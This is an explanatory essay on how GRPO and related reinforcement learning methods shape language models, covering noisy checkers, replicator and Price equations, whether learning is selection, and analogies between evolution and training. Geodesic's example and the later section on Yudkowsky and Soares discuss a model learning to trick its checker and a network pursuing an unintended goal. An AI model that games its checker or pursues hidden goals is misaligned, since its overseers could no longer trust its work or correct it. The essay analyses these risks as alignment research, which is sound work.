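Language models write an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For mathematics and programming, developers often train them with a checker, a program that gives an answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced a widely used method for this in 2024, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It has four steps:

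1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. A policy-gradient step makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each passing answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

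Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, simplified this process by sorting the possible answers to a prompt into reasoning modes, such as different ways of solving the problem, and treating each mode as an action with its own softmax score. Under GRPO, the mode probabilities then follow what they call replicator-style dynamics, though this is strictly the ordinary-gradient flow with its extra factor of x_i. They obtain the replicator equation itself only by adding a KL penalty for moving away from the current probabilities at each step, as in mirror descent.

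### When a bad checker reverses learning

Checkers make mistakes. A set of test cases may miss a bug or reject a correct program that formats its output differently. Let TPR be the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer, and FPR the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Rad and colleagues found that the direction of learning depends only on

J = TPR − FPR.

If the checker's mistakes on different answers are independent, a correct answer gets an average weight of TPR × m₁ + (1 − TPR) × m₀ and a wrong one gets FPR × m₁ + (1 − FPR) × m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights that GRPO gives to accepted and rejected answers. The difference is J(m₁ − m₀), where J = TPR − FPR. GRPO never gives an accepted answer a negative weight or a rejected answer a positive one, so m₁ is larger than m₀ and the difference has the same sign as J.

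In large groups, m₁ − m₀ equals 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p for the total probability of wrong answers, the ordinary gradient gives

dp/dt = −(J/σ) C p²(1 − p)².

The number C is 2 if there is one correct and one wrong mode, and smaller if the probability is spread over several modes. If J is positive, p falls towards zero even with a poor checker. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers.

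Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the speed of learning but not its outcome as long as J stays positive, and estimate that learning with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. That estimate holds when half the answers are wrong but is too low near the end of training. If the checker errs a quarter of the time in each direction (J = 0.5) and only 1% of answers are still wrong, learning is about nine times slower than with a perfect checker, because the normalisation then divides by noise from the checker's errors.

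To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight answers. They changed the checker's verdicts at random to produce different values of J. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives the averages of five runs after 1,410 training steps.

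| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The signs agree with the prediction. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether noisy and clean training lead to the same final accuracy.

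Of the two checkers with J = 0.3, the one that never rejects a correct answer did worse than the one that never accepts a wrong answer. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for the last stage of learning, but those formulas favour the checker that did worse. The speed of learning early in training explains the result better. When 87% of answers are wrong, σ is 0.19 for the checker that accepts no wrong answers and 0.44 for the other, so by the formula, learning is more than twice as fast with the first. The advantage would reverse once the model got more than half its answers right.

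The formula alone does not explain the collapse at J = −0.1. By the formula, this checker should move the model about a third as fast as the second checker, which has J = 0.3, and in the opposite direction. Yet the model lost 12.6 percentage points with this checker and gained only 1.8 with the second. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer answers, which get a reward of zero for exceeding the length limit even when they would have been correct. That would lower J further.

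Real checkers don't make mistakes at random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction with flawed test suites that accepted too many wrong programs but still had a positive J. It reports that the share of wrongly accepted answers fell in one of three model families, as the theory predicts, and stayed flat in the other two, even when training continued for twice as long.

A checker may also make the same mistake on several answers in one group, for instance when they share a bug that no test covers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) describes a way to examine this. If each of eight answers passed independently with a probability of 0.13, about a third of groups would have the same reward for all eight. A higher share suggests that rewards within a group are related, although differences in difficulty between prompts would also raise it.

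### How training narrows the range of correct answers

A checker treats all correct answers alike, so it is not obvious what should happen to two correct approaches to a problem. Under the replicator equation their ratio stays constant, because both have the same advantage over the average. The ordinary gradient makes the more common one pull ahead. If modes i and k both have the highest reward u, the difference between their scores grows at the rate

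(x_i − x_k)(u − ū),

which is positive whenever i is more common and some probability remains on worse answers.

Suppose two correct modes start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong mode has the remaining 0.7. When the wrong mode has fallen to 0.01, the ordinary gradient has raised the first correct mode to about 0.925 and lowered the second to 0.065, increasing their ratio from 2 to 14. Under the replicator equation, they would be at 0.66 and 0.33. GRPO's normalisation changes how fast the probabilities move under the ordinary gradient, but not the path they follow.

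Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that the ratio always increases and that every action with less than the highest reward eventually dies out. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, gave a shorter proof in 2026 and simulated the process with small groups of sampled answers. Even when two actions had equal rewards and equal starting probabilities, one could take over because the learner happened to sample it more often in the first few steps. Smaller groups and larger steps made the outcome more variable.

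Geodesic also considered a model that can attempt a task honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or trick the checker, for a certain reward of 1. If the honest approach starts with probability 0.2 and the trick with 0.02, and all other attempts fail and earn nothing, the ordinary gradient raises the score of the honest approach more than seven times as fast. This only delays the trick. The model still ends up using it, because the continuous path always ends at the highest reward. Under the replicator equation, the trick would gain on the honest approach from the start. Geodesic presents this example as a source of intuition and says it does not prove that language models behave this way.

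In a rival account, *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) model training as a flow under the Fisher–Shahshahani metric, with one score for each complete answer. GRPO then has no effect, on average, on the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers, and diversity disappears only through chance. Each group is a random sample, so the ratio fluctuates, and an answer that becomes very rare seldom appears in a group again. Biologists call the same process in finite populations genetic drift.

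The two accounts disagree because one uses the ordinary gradient and the other the natural gradient. GRPO, as Rad and colleagues describe it, takes ordinary gradient steps, which favours the first account for a table of scores. Training the same starting model many times could distinguish the two accounts. If the initially more common approach gains in most runs, the gradient is favouring it. If it gains and loses about equally often, chance alone could explain the narrowing.

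Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose preserving variety by adding an entropy term and a penalty for concentrating on correct answers that resemble one another. They prove that the flow then has a single resting point, where the model uses many answers. Entropy alone also preserves wrong answers. With an entropy weight of 0.2, each wrong answer keeps about 0.7% of the probability of a correct one. If there were a thousand wrong answers for every correct one, the model would be wrong about 87% of the time.

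### Where the equation stops applying

All these equations give each action its own score. In a network, a change in the weights that raises one score usually moves others. Let K_ik measure how far a step that raises the score of action k also raises the score of action i. Under the rule of Hennes and colleagues,

dy_i/dt = Σ_k K_ik (u_k − ū).

This gives the replicator equation if K_ik is 1 when i = k and 0 otherwise. Suppose that A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and that a step for A or B also moves the other's score half as far in the same direction. Under the replicator equation, the probability of B falls at a rate of 0.01. With the shared weights, it rises at a rate of 0.031 even though B's reward is 0, because the step that raises A's score also raises B's. Hennes and colleagues state that their rule is a natural gradient only at the network's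 output, and that a full natural gradient would take a great deal of computation for large networks.

Rad and colleagues assume that each reasoning mode has its own score, although answers that begin with the same tokens depend on the same early choices. In an experiment that shows how far an update can spread, Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters on multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

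Barzdukas and colleagues next rewarded correct answers on questions labelled A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on these questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on those labelled B, although the underlying questions were the same. If each prompt had its own table of scores, training on one label could not have affected the other. They built the model to fail in this way, so the result does not show how often ordinary training causes the same failure. They saw the same pattern in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A selection equation might still describe the competition between Alice and Bob, but each action in the equation would then be a way of responding to many prompts at once.

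Shared weights also make GRPO's normalisation more important. Dividing by σ changes only the speed of training on a single prompt, but with many prompts it also changes how much each one contributes to the shared weights. With a perfect checker, σ is about 0.1 for a problem the model gets right 1% of the time and 0.5 for one it gets right half the time, so the division increases the hard problem's weight fivefold relative to the easier one. In groups of eight, however, about 92% of the hard problem's groups contain no correct answer and so contribute nothing. Rad and colleagues normalised rewards in all their runs, so they did not isolate this effect. Geodesic left out the division by σ and expects similar behaviour with it.

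GRPO usually includes clipping, which stops an answer from contributing to an update once its probability has moved too far from its value when the answer was sampled. With a limit of 20%, an answer with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping has no first-order effect when the steps are small compared with the limit. They kept clipping on during training, so their experiments are compatible with that claim but do not test it.

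The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, often adds momentum by moving partly in the direction of earlier gradients. What the learner does next then depends on its recent motion as well as its current probabilities. If steps are small enough, momentum mostly changes the speed of learning, but at larger steps the learner may overshoot. Many optimisers also enlarge the steps for weights whose gradients have been small, which could reduce the ordinary gradient's delay with rare actions. The equations of Rad and colleagues, Geodesic, and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar all omit momentum.

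Finally, developers often add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Mirror descent instead penalizes moving away from the current probabilities at each step, which leads to the replicator equation. The penalty based on the starting model keeps pulling the probabilities back toward their starting values, much as forgetting does. Suppose there is one correct and one wrong mode, each with a starting probability of 0.5, and the penalty's coefficient is half the step size for rewards. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the model is then still wrong about 18% of the time, even with a perfect checker. With a negative J, the same pull prevents complete collapse.

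Rad and colleagues derived these effects but did not test them, because they set the penalty to zero in their experiments. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* points out that the penalty can also change the model when every answer in a group has received the same reward, in which case the rewards have no effect.

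## Whether learning and gradient training are forms of selection, 1981–2026

Learning and natural selection could share the replicator equation without learning being a form of selection. A weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in an electric circuit also follow the same equation, but the circuit is not a kind of spring. Psychologists have nevertheless claimed for decades that learning is a form of selection, and researchers now argue about whether gradient training is too.

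### The case from psychology

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought, and the growth of knowledge in general, as blind variation and selective retention. Such a process needs a source of variants, a consistent way of selecting among them and a way of keeping the successful ones. Variation is blind if it arises without advance knowledge of what will succeed, even if it isn't random. For example, past payoffs may lead a learner following Cross's rule to choose action A 99% of the time, but its choices are still blind because it cannot foresee the next payoff.

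The best-known version of the claim is *Selection by Consequences* (1981), in which the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described three kinds of selection. Natural selection shapes species, reinforcement shapes individual behaviour, and a third kind shapes cultures. *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* recounts how Skinner connected them. The first consequence was reproduction, which presumably began with a molecule that could copy itself. Much later, natural selection produced animals with some behaviour that had no particular trigger and a nervous system that certain consequences could affect, so reinforcement could act on that behaviour.

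Skinner wanted this account to replace explanations that put a planner inside the animal. Thorndike's cats learned to press a bar or slide a latch to escape from a box and reach some fish. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts that their escape times fell gradually, which convinced Thorndike that they had not suddenly understood the latch. Both psychologists thought the link between a movement and its reward, rather than the cat, selected the movement. *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* defends the same view in general terms, classing reinforcement with natural selection and holding that neither works towards a purpose.

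A definition of selection this broad may end up covering everything. David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn addressed this problem in 2001 with a general account meant to fit biological evolution, the immune system and operant learning (learning from the consequences of one's own actions). They required repeated cycles of copying with variation, in which some variants leave more copies because of how they interact with their environment. The immune system fits well because cells whose antibodies bind to an invader multiply, and their descendants make similar antibodies. Operant learning is a harder case because it is less obvious what makes copies of what.

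### What Cross's rule copies

Biologists often use Richard Lewontin's looser test from 1970, which requires variation, differences in success and inheritance. Under Cross's rule, variation means that the learner has at least two actions with positive probability, and differences in success are differences in payoff. Inheritance is the least clear of the three, because the learner's probabilities carry over from one round to the next, but a choice of A in one round is not the offspring of an earlier choice of A.

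We can build Cross's rule out of copying. Suppose an urn holds 1,000 balls, with colours in proportion to the learner's probabilities. The learner draws a ball, takes the matching action and receives a payoff u. It then throws away a random fraction θu of all the balls and replaces them with copies of the ball it drew. With θ = 0.1 and u = 0.8, it replaces 80 balls. If the chosen action had 500 balls, it loses about 40 and gains 80, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.54, as Cross's rule requires. Biologists use a similar model for oysters, because the young of one lucky parent can replace a large part of the population.

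But a learner could also store its probabilities as numbers, adjust them by arithmetic, and make the same choices without copying anything. So on Hull, Langman and Glenn's definition, whether a Cross learner undergoes selection depends on its internal mechanism, which an experimenter cannot determine from the learner's choices alone.

Random changes in learning also resemble genetic drift. If every action always pays u, no action has an advantage, but each round still changes the probabilities. With two actions, the variance of one step is (θu)²x(1 − x). This equals the variance from one generation of genetic drift in a population of 1/(θu)² individuals, each with a randomly chosen parent. For θ = 0.1 and u = 0.5, that population has 400 members, and the average value of x(1 − x), which is zero when the learner uses only one action, halves about every 277 rounds.

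Such a learner would repeat whatever it happened to be doing when rewards arrived. Skinner thought animals did this and called it superstition. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* reviews research in which rewards arrive whatever the subject does, and finds little support for such accidental reinforcement. That counts against Cross's rule as a literal description of animals, at least with large steps. With θ = 0.01, the halving would take almost 28,000 rounds, and few experiments would last long enough to show it.

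Cross's rule differs most from biological evolution in that, like the replicator equation, it cannot introduce new variants. A cat that never touches the latch will never learn to slide it. In animals, new behaviour comes from variation in existing behaviour. No two presses of a bar are quite alike, and a trainer who rewards only the harder presses will soon see presses harder than any the animal made before. Cross's rule treats all of these as the same action, "pressing the bar", so it describes how existing alternatives spread or disappear but not how adaptations build on one another.

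Other models add the missing part. According to *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, the psychologists J. J McDowell and William Baum both treat the behaviours of one organism like the members of a population. If a pigeon pecks a key and gets food, pecking becomes more common relative to the pigeon's other possible behaviours. In McDowell's computer model, each potential behaviour is a string of binary digits. Behaviours close to a rewarded one become parents, their strings recombine, and mutation occasionally flips a digit, which produces behaviours new to the simulated animal. The model meets the textbook conditions for selection better than Cross's rule does, but only because McDowell wrote reproduction and mutation into the program.

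### The Price equation

One way to avoid arguing about copies is to define selection by its effect on averages. In 1970 George Price, an American working on evolution in London, published an equation that does this. Let x_i be the share of type i before some change and x_i′ its share afterwards. Its relative fitness is w_i = x_i′/x_i, so a type that grows from 20% to 22% has a fitness of 1.1. Let z_i be any measurable trait of the type. Then

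change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The covariance is positive if types with a higher z gained share. The second term is the average change in the trait within each type, weighted by the type's new share. The equation follows from the definition of an average and requires no assumptions about nature.

It applies to a single round of Cross's rule. The learner from earlier has payoffs of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, even odds and θ = 0.1, and z is the payoff. If the learner chooses A, the probability of A rises to 0.54. A's fitness is then 1.08 and B's is 0.92, and the covariance is 0.016, which matches the rise in the average payoff from 0.6 to 0.616. If A's payoff drops to 0.7 during the same round, the second term is 0.54 × (−0.1) = −0.054, and the average payoff falls by 0.038.

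Suppose the learner chooses B instead. The probability of A falls to 0.48, so B has a fitness of 1.04 and A has a fitness of 0.96, although A's reward is twice as large. Fitness in the Price equation measures growth, whatever the cause, so it can reflect a chance choice as easily as a larger reward.

A person might read in a book that A pays more and at once go from choosing A half the time to choosing it 90% of the time. A then has a fitness of 1.8, B has a fitness of 0.2, and the covariance is 0.16, which equals the rise in the person's average payoff. The Price equation holds, although no trial and error took place. It would also hold if the person had misread the book and switched to B. Because the equation holds for insight, instruction and mistakes, the fact that it also holds for reinforcement is no evidence that reinforcement is selection in the sense that Campbell or Hull had in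 mind.

Theorists disagree about how much meaning to give the covariance. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) reads the equation as dividing any change into natural selection and environmental change. *Price's equation made clear* also treats it as a general theory of selection, defined as change due to changing frequencies, but warns that many covariances have nothing to do with selection. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls the division "an accounting correspondence" that supplies no law for how fitness behaves. This last description fits the example of the book best, since the equation holds whatever caused the change, and it is still useful.

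### Reinforcers as predictors of fitness

In *The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement*, Borgstede and Eggert (2021) tried to use the Price equation to bring learning and evolution into a single model. Earlier theories had relied on an analogy, treating behaviours as if they were organisms. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* criticises this approach for leaving learning and evolution as two separate processes that happen to look alike.

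*Behavioral selection in structured populations* describes the two steps that make this possible. The first is to treat an individual as its own offspring, so that its fitness over a short period is its chance of surviving. The second is to replace fitness, which nobody can observe from hour to hour, with a statistical predictor of it, such as food for a hungry bird. A reinforcer is then anything that predicts fitness in the circumstances, and the theory doesn't need to assume that the bird enjoys it.

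For example, a bird visits a bush for 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes and finds 1, 2, 3 and 4 berries. The covariance between minutes and berries is 2.5. Suppose each extra berry predicts a 0.01 higher relative chance of survival, and nothing else connected with survival varies with visit length. The selection term then lengthens the average visit by 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025 minutes, or 1.5 seconds.

The second Price term has to cover everything else, such as the bird leaving early because a hawk appeared. With that term included, the equation again fits any behaviour. The theory has empirical content only because of two further claims, both of which could be false: that reinforcers predict fitness, and that the covariance term accounts for most of what we call learning. Rats, for example, work for saccharin, which is sweet but contains no calories. A defender can plausibly answer that sweetness did predict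 food where rats evolved, but the theory is then hard to test unless someone specifies the relevant environment before seeing what the rats do.

*The formal foundation of an evolutionary theory of reinforcement* claims to be the first to derive reinforcement learning and natural selection from one principle within a single model. Even if that is right, a bird's future survival cannot alter its brain in the present, so some mechanism in the brain has to respond to berries, and earlier natural selection has to have built it. The theory describes what such a mechanism would achieve if it worked well. Cross's rule is one candidate for the mechanism, and the Price equation gives no reason to prefer it over any other.

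### Frank's common form for selection and gradient descent

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has taken the Price equation much further. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods in the form

Δz = Mf + b + ξ.

Here z is a list of traits in biology, or of adjustable parameters in a learning program. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or parameter. The metric M is a matrix that stretches or shrinks movement in different directions, b is a bias, and ξ is noise that averages zero.

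Frank starts with the covariance term. For a single trait, he fits a straight line to a plot of fitness against the trait and calls its slope f. The covariance of fitness and trait is then f times the variance of the trait. If half a population has z = 1 and fitness 0.9, and the other half has z = 3 and fitness 1.1, the variance is 1 and the slope is 0.1, so the average trait rises by 0.1, from 2 to 2.1. With several traits, the variance becomes M, a matrix of variances and covariances. The second Price term becomes the bias b, and Frank adds the noise separately.

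To derive gradient descent, Frank lets the population cluster around one point, so that the slope of the fitted line becomes the ordinary gradient there. But the variances then shrink towards zero, which would stop movement, so he replaces M with another matrix. For plain gradient descent, this matrix is the step size times the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. For Newton's method, which uses curvature to choose its steps, it is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. Frank justifies the replacement by pointing out that the change in z depends only on M, f, b and ξ, so the result is the same whether M comes from a population or is chosen by a programmer.

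This matters for the claim that gradient descent is selection. If the two halves of the population in the example have traits of 1.9 and 2.1, the slope is still 0.1, but the variance is 0.01, and the average rises by only 0.001 per generation. If everyone has z = 2, the average doesn't rise at all, because there is no variation to select from. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 would move by 0.1 in both of these cases and in the original example. Frank himself says that natural processes set M in biology, while in learning algorithms someone chooses it. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't need variation, which is one of Lewontin's conditions and Campbell's starting point.

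Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks, shows how broad the form is. It keeps a running average of past gradients and divides each step by a measure of the size of recent gradients. In Frank's version, the current gradient is the force, the division gives M, and the running average is part of the bias. Suppose that the current gradient is 2, the running average before this step was 1, and each update keeps 90% of the old average. Adam's step is then proportional to M × (2 + 9), with 2 parts in 11 coming from the force and 9 from the bias. Since the bias comes from the second term of the Price equation, most of this step corresponds to the part of the equation that biologists do not call selection.

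Frank states that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis" and that fitness, as the Price equation uses it, is a tautology. He distinguishes three uses: describing a change after it has happened, inferring the causes of observed changes, and calculating a change from known causes. Only the first is safe from error, because it defines fitness as whatever makes the equation true.

Börgers and Sarin's theorem is one of the calculations. They specified a learning rule and payoffs beforehand, then worked out how the learner's behavior would change. The result could have differed from the replicator equation, and it does for rules that punish failure. The Price equation, by contrast, would hold however the learner behaved.

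An identity can still be useful, because Frank's form makes it easy to see what two methods have in common and where they differ, and a technique from one field may solve a problem in another. In one of his examples, the lesson comes from a difference between natural selection and CMA-ES, a search method that tests a cloud of candidate solutions and shifts the cloud towards the better ones. Under strong selection, a natural population loses variation in the direction where it is improving, and progress slows until mutation restores the variation. CMA-ES avoids this by deliberately keeping the cloud wide.

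### Random mutation and the gradient

The replicator results concern selection among a learner's actions. Training a neural network also involves a search among settings of its parameters, often billions of numbers, and whether that search is a form of selection is a separate question. In reinforcement learning, a network tries out different actions, and the successful ones become more frequent. But the network has only one set of parameters at any time, so no sets compete, and the training program calculates the direction in which to change it.

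Oly Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, has proved a connection between this second search and evolution. He represents a genome as a list of numbers and fitness as a fixed function of them. A parent leaves two offspring, an exact copy and a mutant. The mutation is very small and equally likely to go in any direction. Only one offspring survives, and the mutant's chance of surviving increases with its fitness advantage. If the copy survives, the process repeats. The lineage takes one step each time a mutant survives.

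For a small enough mutation, the change in fitness depends only on the mutation's length and its angle to the gradient. Every mutation has a mirror image with the same uphill part and the opposite sideways part. Both have the same chance of surviving, so the sideways parts cancel on average. An uphill mutation survives more often than its downhill opposite, so the uphill parts do not cancel, and the average step points exactly along the gradient.

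If a mutant survives with probability ½ plus s times its advantage, and a mutation changes each number in the genome with variance σ², the average step is 2sσ² times the gradient. With s = ¼, σ = 0.01 and a gradient of 1, the average step is 0.00005. A typical mutation moves the lineage 200 times as far, by 0.01 in either direction.

Smaller steps do not help here, although they solved a similar problem for Cross's rule. Halving σ halves the typical deviation but divides the average step by four. The lineage then needs four times as many steps to get equally far, and the smaller deviations add up to as much noise as before. With this kind of selection, the lineage therefore follows the gradient on average but need not stay near the gradient's path, however small the mutations. If instead the fitter offspring always survives, the average step is about 0.8σ regardless of how steep the slope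 is, and smaller mutations do reduce the noise.

Sourbut called his result an equivalence between natural selection and stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The pseudonymous machine learning writer nostalgebraist objected that the two differ in several properties that an equivalence would have to preserve.

The noise in stochastic gradient descent has a different structure from the noise in Sourbut's model. Stochastic gradient descent calculates each gradient from a small random batch of training examples, and the batch determines the noise. If each example pushes one weight by a random amount that averages zero, and a second weight by exactly twice as much, then every batch also moves the second weight twice as far as the first. In Sourbut's model, the two would move independently because mutations have no preferred direction. Sourbut replied that a more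 realistic model, in which organisms face a random sample of environments, could produce such correlations, and that geneticists do find them.

Step sizes also differ. In plain gradient descent, the programmer sets a learning rate that the gradient doesn't affect, whereas the equivalent quantity in Sourbut's model can depend on the gradient, as it does when the fitter offspring always survives. Sourbut answered that methods such as Adam also alter the step size, and doubted that the differences matter for the conclusions people want to draw. But nostalgebraist argued that developers keep inventing new optimisers because the differences matter a great deal. Adam, for example, is much faster than plain gradient descent and finds solutions with different properties.

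The proof also needs infinitesimal mutations, whereas much of gradient descent's practical success comes from working with fairly large steps. When mutations are larger, selection responds to curvature, which a gradient step ignores. For a lineage at the top of a ridge, a mutation of 0.2 might lower fitness by 2 across the ridge but by only 0.02 along it. The gradient there is zero, so gradient descent would not move. If the odds of survival depend exponentially on fitness, a mutant across the ridge survives about 12% of the time and one along the ridge about 49.5%, so the lineage wanders along the ridge.

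The most damaging objection is that the result follows from the symmetry of the set-up. Mutations have no preferred direction, and in the limit of tiny mutations fitness affects survival only through the gradient, so only the gradient can give the average step a direction. Almost any method that tests small random changes and prefers the better ones would give the same result, which therefore reveals little about natural selection in particular. Sourbut still thought the proof was the neatest account of the relation, took "stochastic gradient descent" to cover a broad family of methods, and considered his discussion of the simplifying assumptions more valuable than the theorem.

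That discussion shows how much the model differs from real populations. Sourbut extended the argument to large populations that mix their genes, provided that mutations stay tiny and each one eventually spreads to the whole population or dies out. He did not extend it to cases where fitness depends on what others do, as in the hawk-dove game. He suggested that evolution in those cases is more like training a program against copies of itself than like ordinary gradient descent.

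Nostalgebraist seems to be right about the word "equivalence". The narrower claim that small random mutations and selection move a genome uphill on average still holds, but it tells us something new only about evolution. Gradient descent was already known to follow the gradient, so an argument that needs only this fact about training gains nothing from the comparison.

### Evolution and dog breeding as models of training

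The comparison matters to people who worry about which goals trained networks will pursue. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to argue that training a network for a goal need not give it that goal. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave descendants, but it produced people who like sex and use contraception. A network rewarded for being helpful might similarly come to pursue something else that accompanied helpfulness during training.

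One critic of the book thinks selective breeding is the better comparison. Developers choose the texts, tasks and rewards, much as breeders choose which dogs have puppies. Over about ten thousand years, dogs have come to release oxytocin, a hormone involved in attachment, when they see human faces, and they have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. Most breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The critic argues that dogs fit the environments in which people selected them, so it is a mistake to ask whether they maximise their number of descendants in every possible environment. Networks will similarly fit the situations in which developers train them, on this view.

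The critic also lists differences between breeding and gradient descent, most of which favor gradient descent. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every weight at every step. A dog's genome contains no concept of what people want from a dog, whereas a large language model can describe its developers' intentions in some detail. The critic admits that a model can describe an intention without sharing it. The example of dogs is not entirely reassuring either, because a superintelligent dog might replace us with owners it found more fun.

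Frank's distinction between heritable and nonheritable learning reveals a gap in both comparisons. In biology, what an individual learns in its lifetime does not enter its genes. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated the consequences in 1987, and Frank describes a simplified version. In that version, an individual succeeds only with one particular string of 20 binary digits, and a random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it. If individuals can alter their digits at random during life, those born close to the target find it more often and leave more offspring. The offspring inherit the original string, not the altered one. Selection gradually produces good starting points for learning.

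Human goals arose in two stages. Evolution shaped brains that find some things rewarding, and each person then learned what to pursue. Gradient descent stores what a network learns directly in its weights, and the next training step starts from those weights. The critic therefore considers human learning closer to training than evolution or breeding is, except that we cannot choose what our own brains reward.

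The replicator results bear on only part of this dispute. They support the premise that training makes rewarded behaviour more common, at least for a learner with a separate score for each action. They do not help to choose between natural selection and breeding, since u_i can be either the number of offspring a wolf raises or the number a breeder allows it to have. The equation also has no term for a system's goal, so two networks that behave identically throughout training have the same probabilities and payoffs, even if one pursues the goal its developers intended and the other pursues a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour.

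Suppose, generously, that we could treat the two aims as competing types within one learner. If they earn the same reward throughout training, the replicator equation keeps their ratio constant, so an unintended aim that starts nine times as strong stays nine times as strong. (The ordinary policy gradient would increase its lead.) The outcome then depends on the aims' initial strengths, which the equation takes as given. But if the developers include some situations where the unintended aim earns less, and its average reward is 0.01 lower as a result, the two aims become equally strong after about 220 units of time, or 2,200 rounds with θ = 0.1.

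The critic is right that the choice of training situations can separate aims that would otherwise be indistinguishable, but Yudkowsky and Soares are also right that reward alone cannot separate aims that call for the same actions throughout training. Skinner saw the same limitation in natural selection, which he thought prepares an organism only for a future that resembles the past that selected it. How often the aims call for different actions in actual training, and which of them a network starts out closer to, depend on the particular network. The critic ends by saying that no analogy can replace experiments on these networks.
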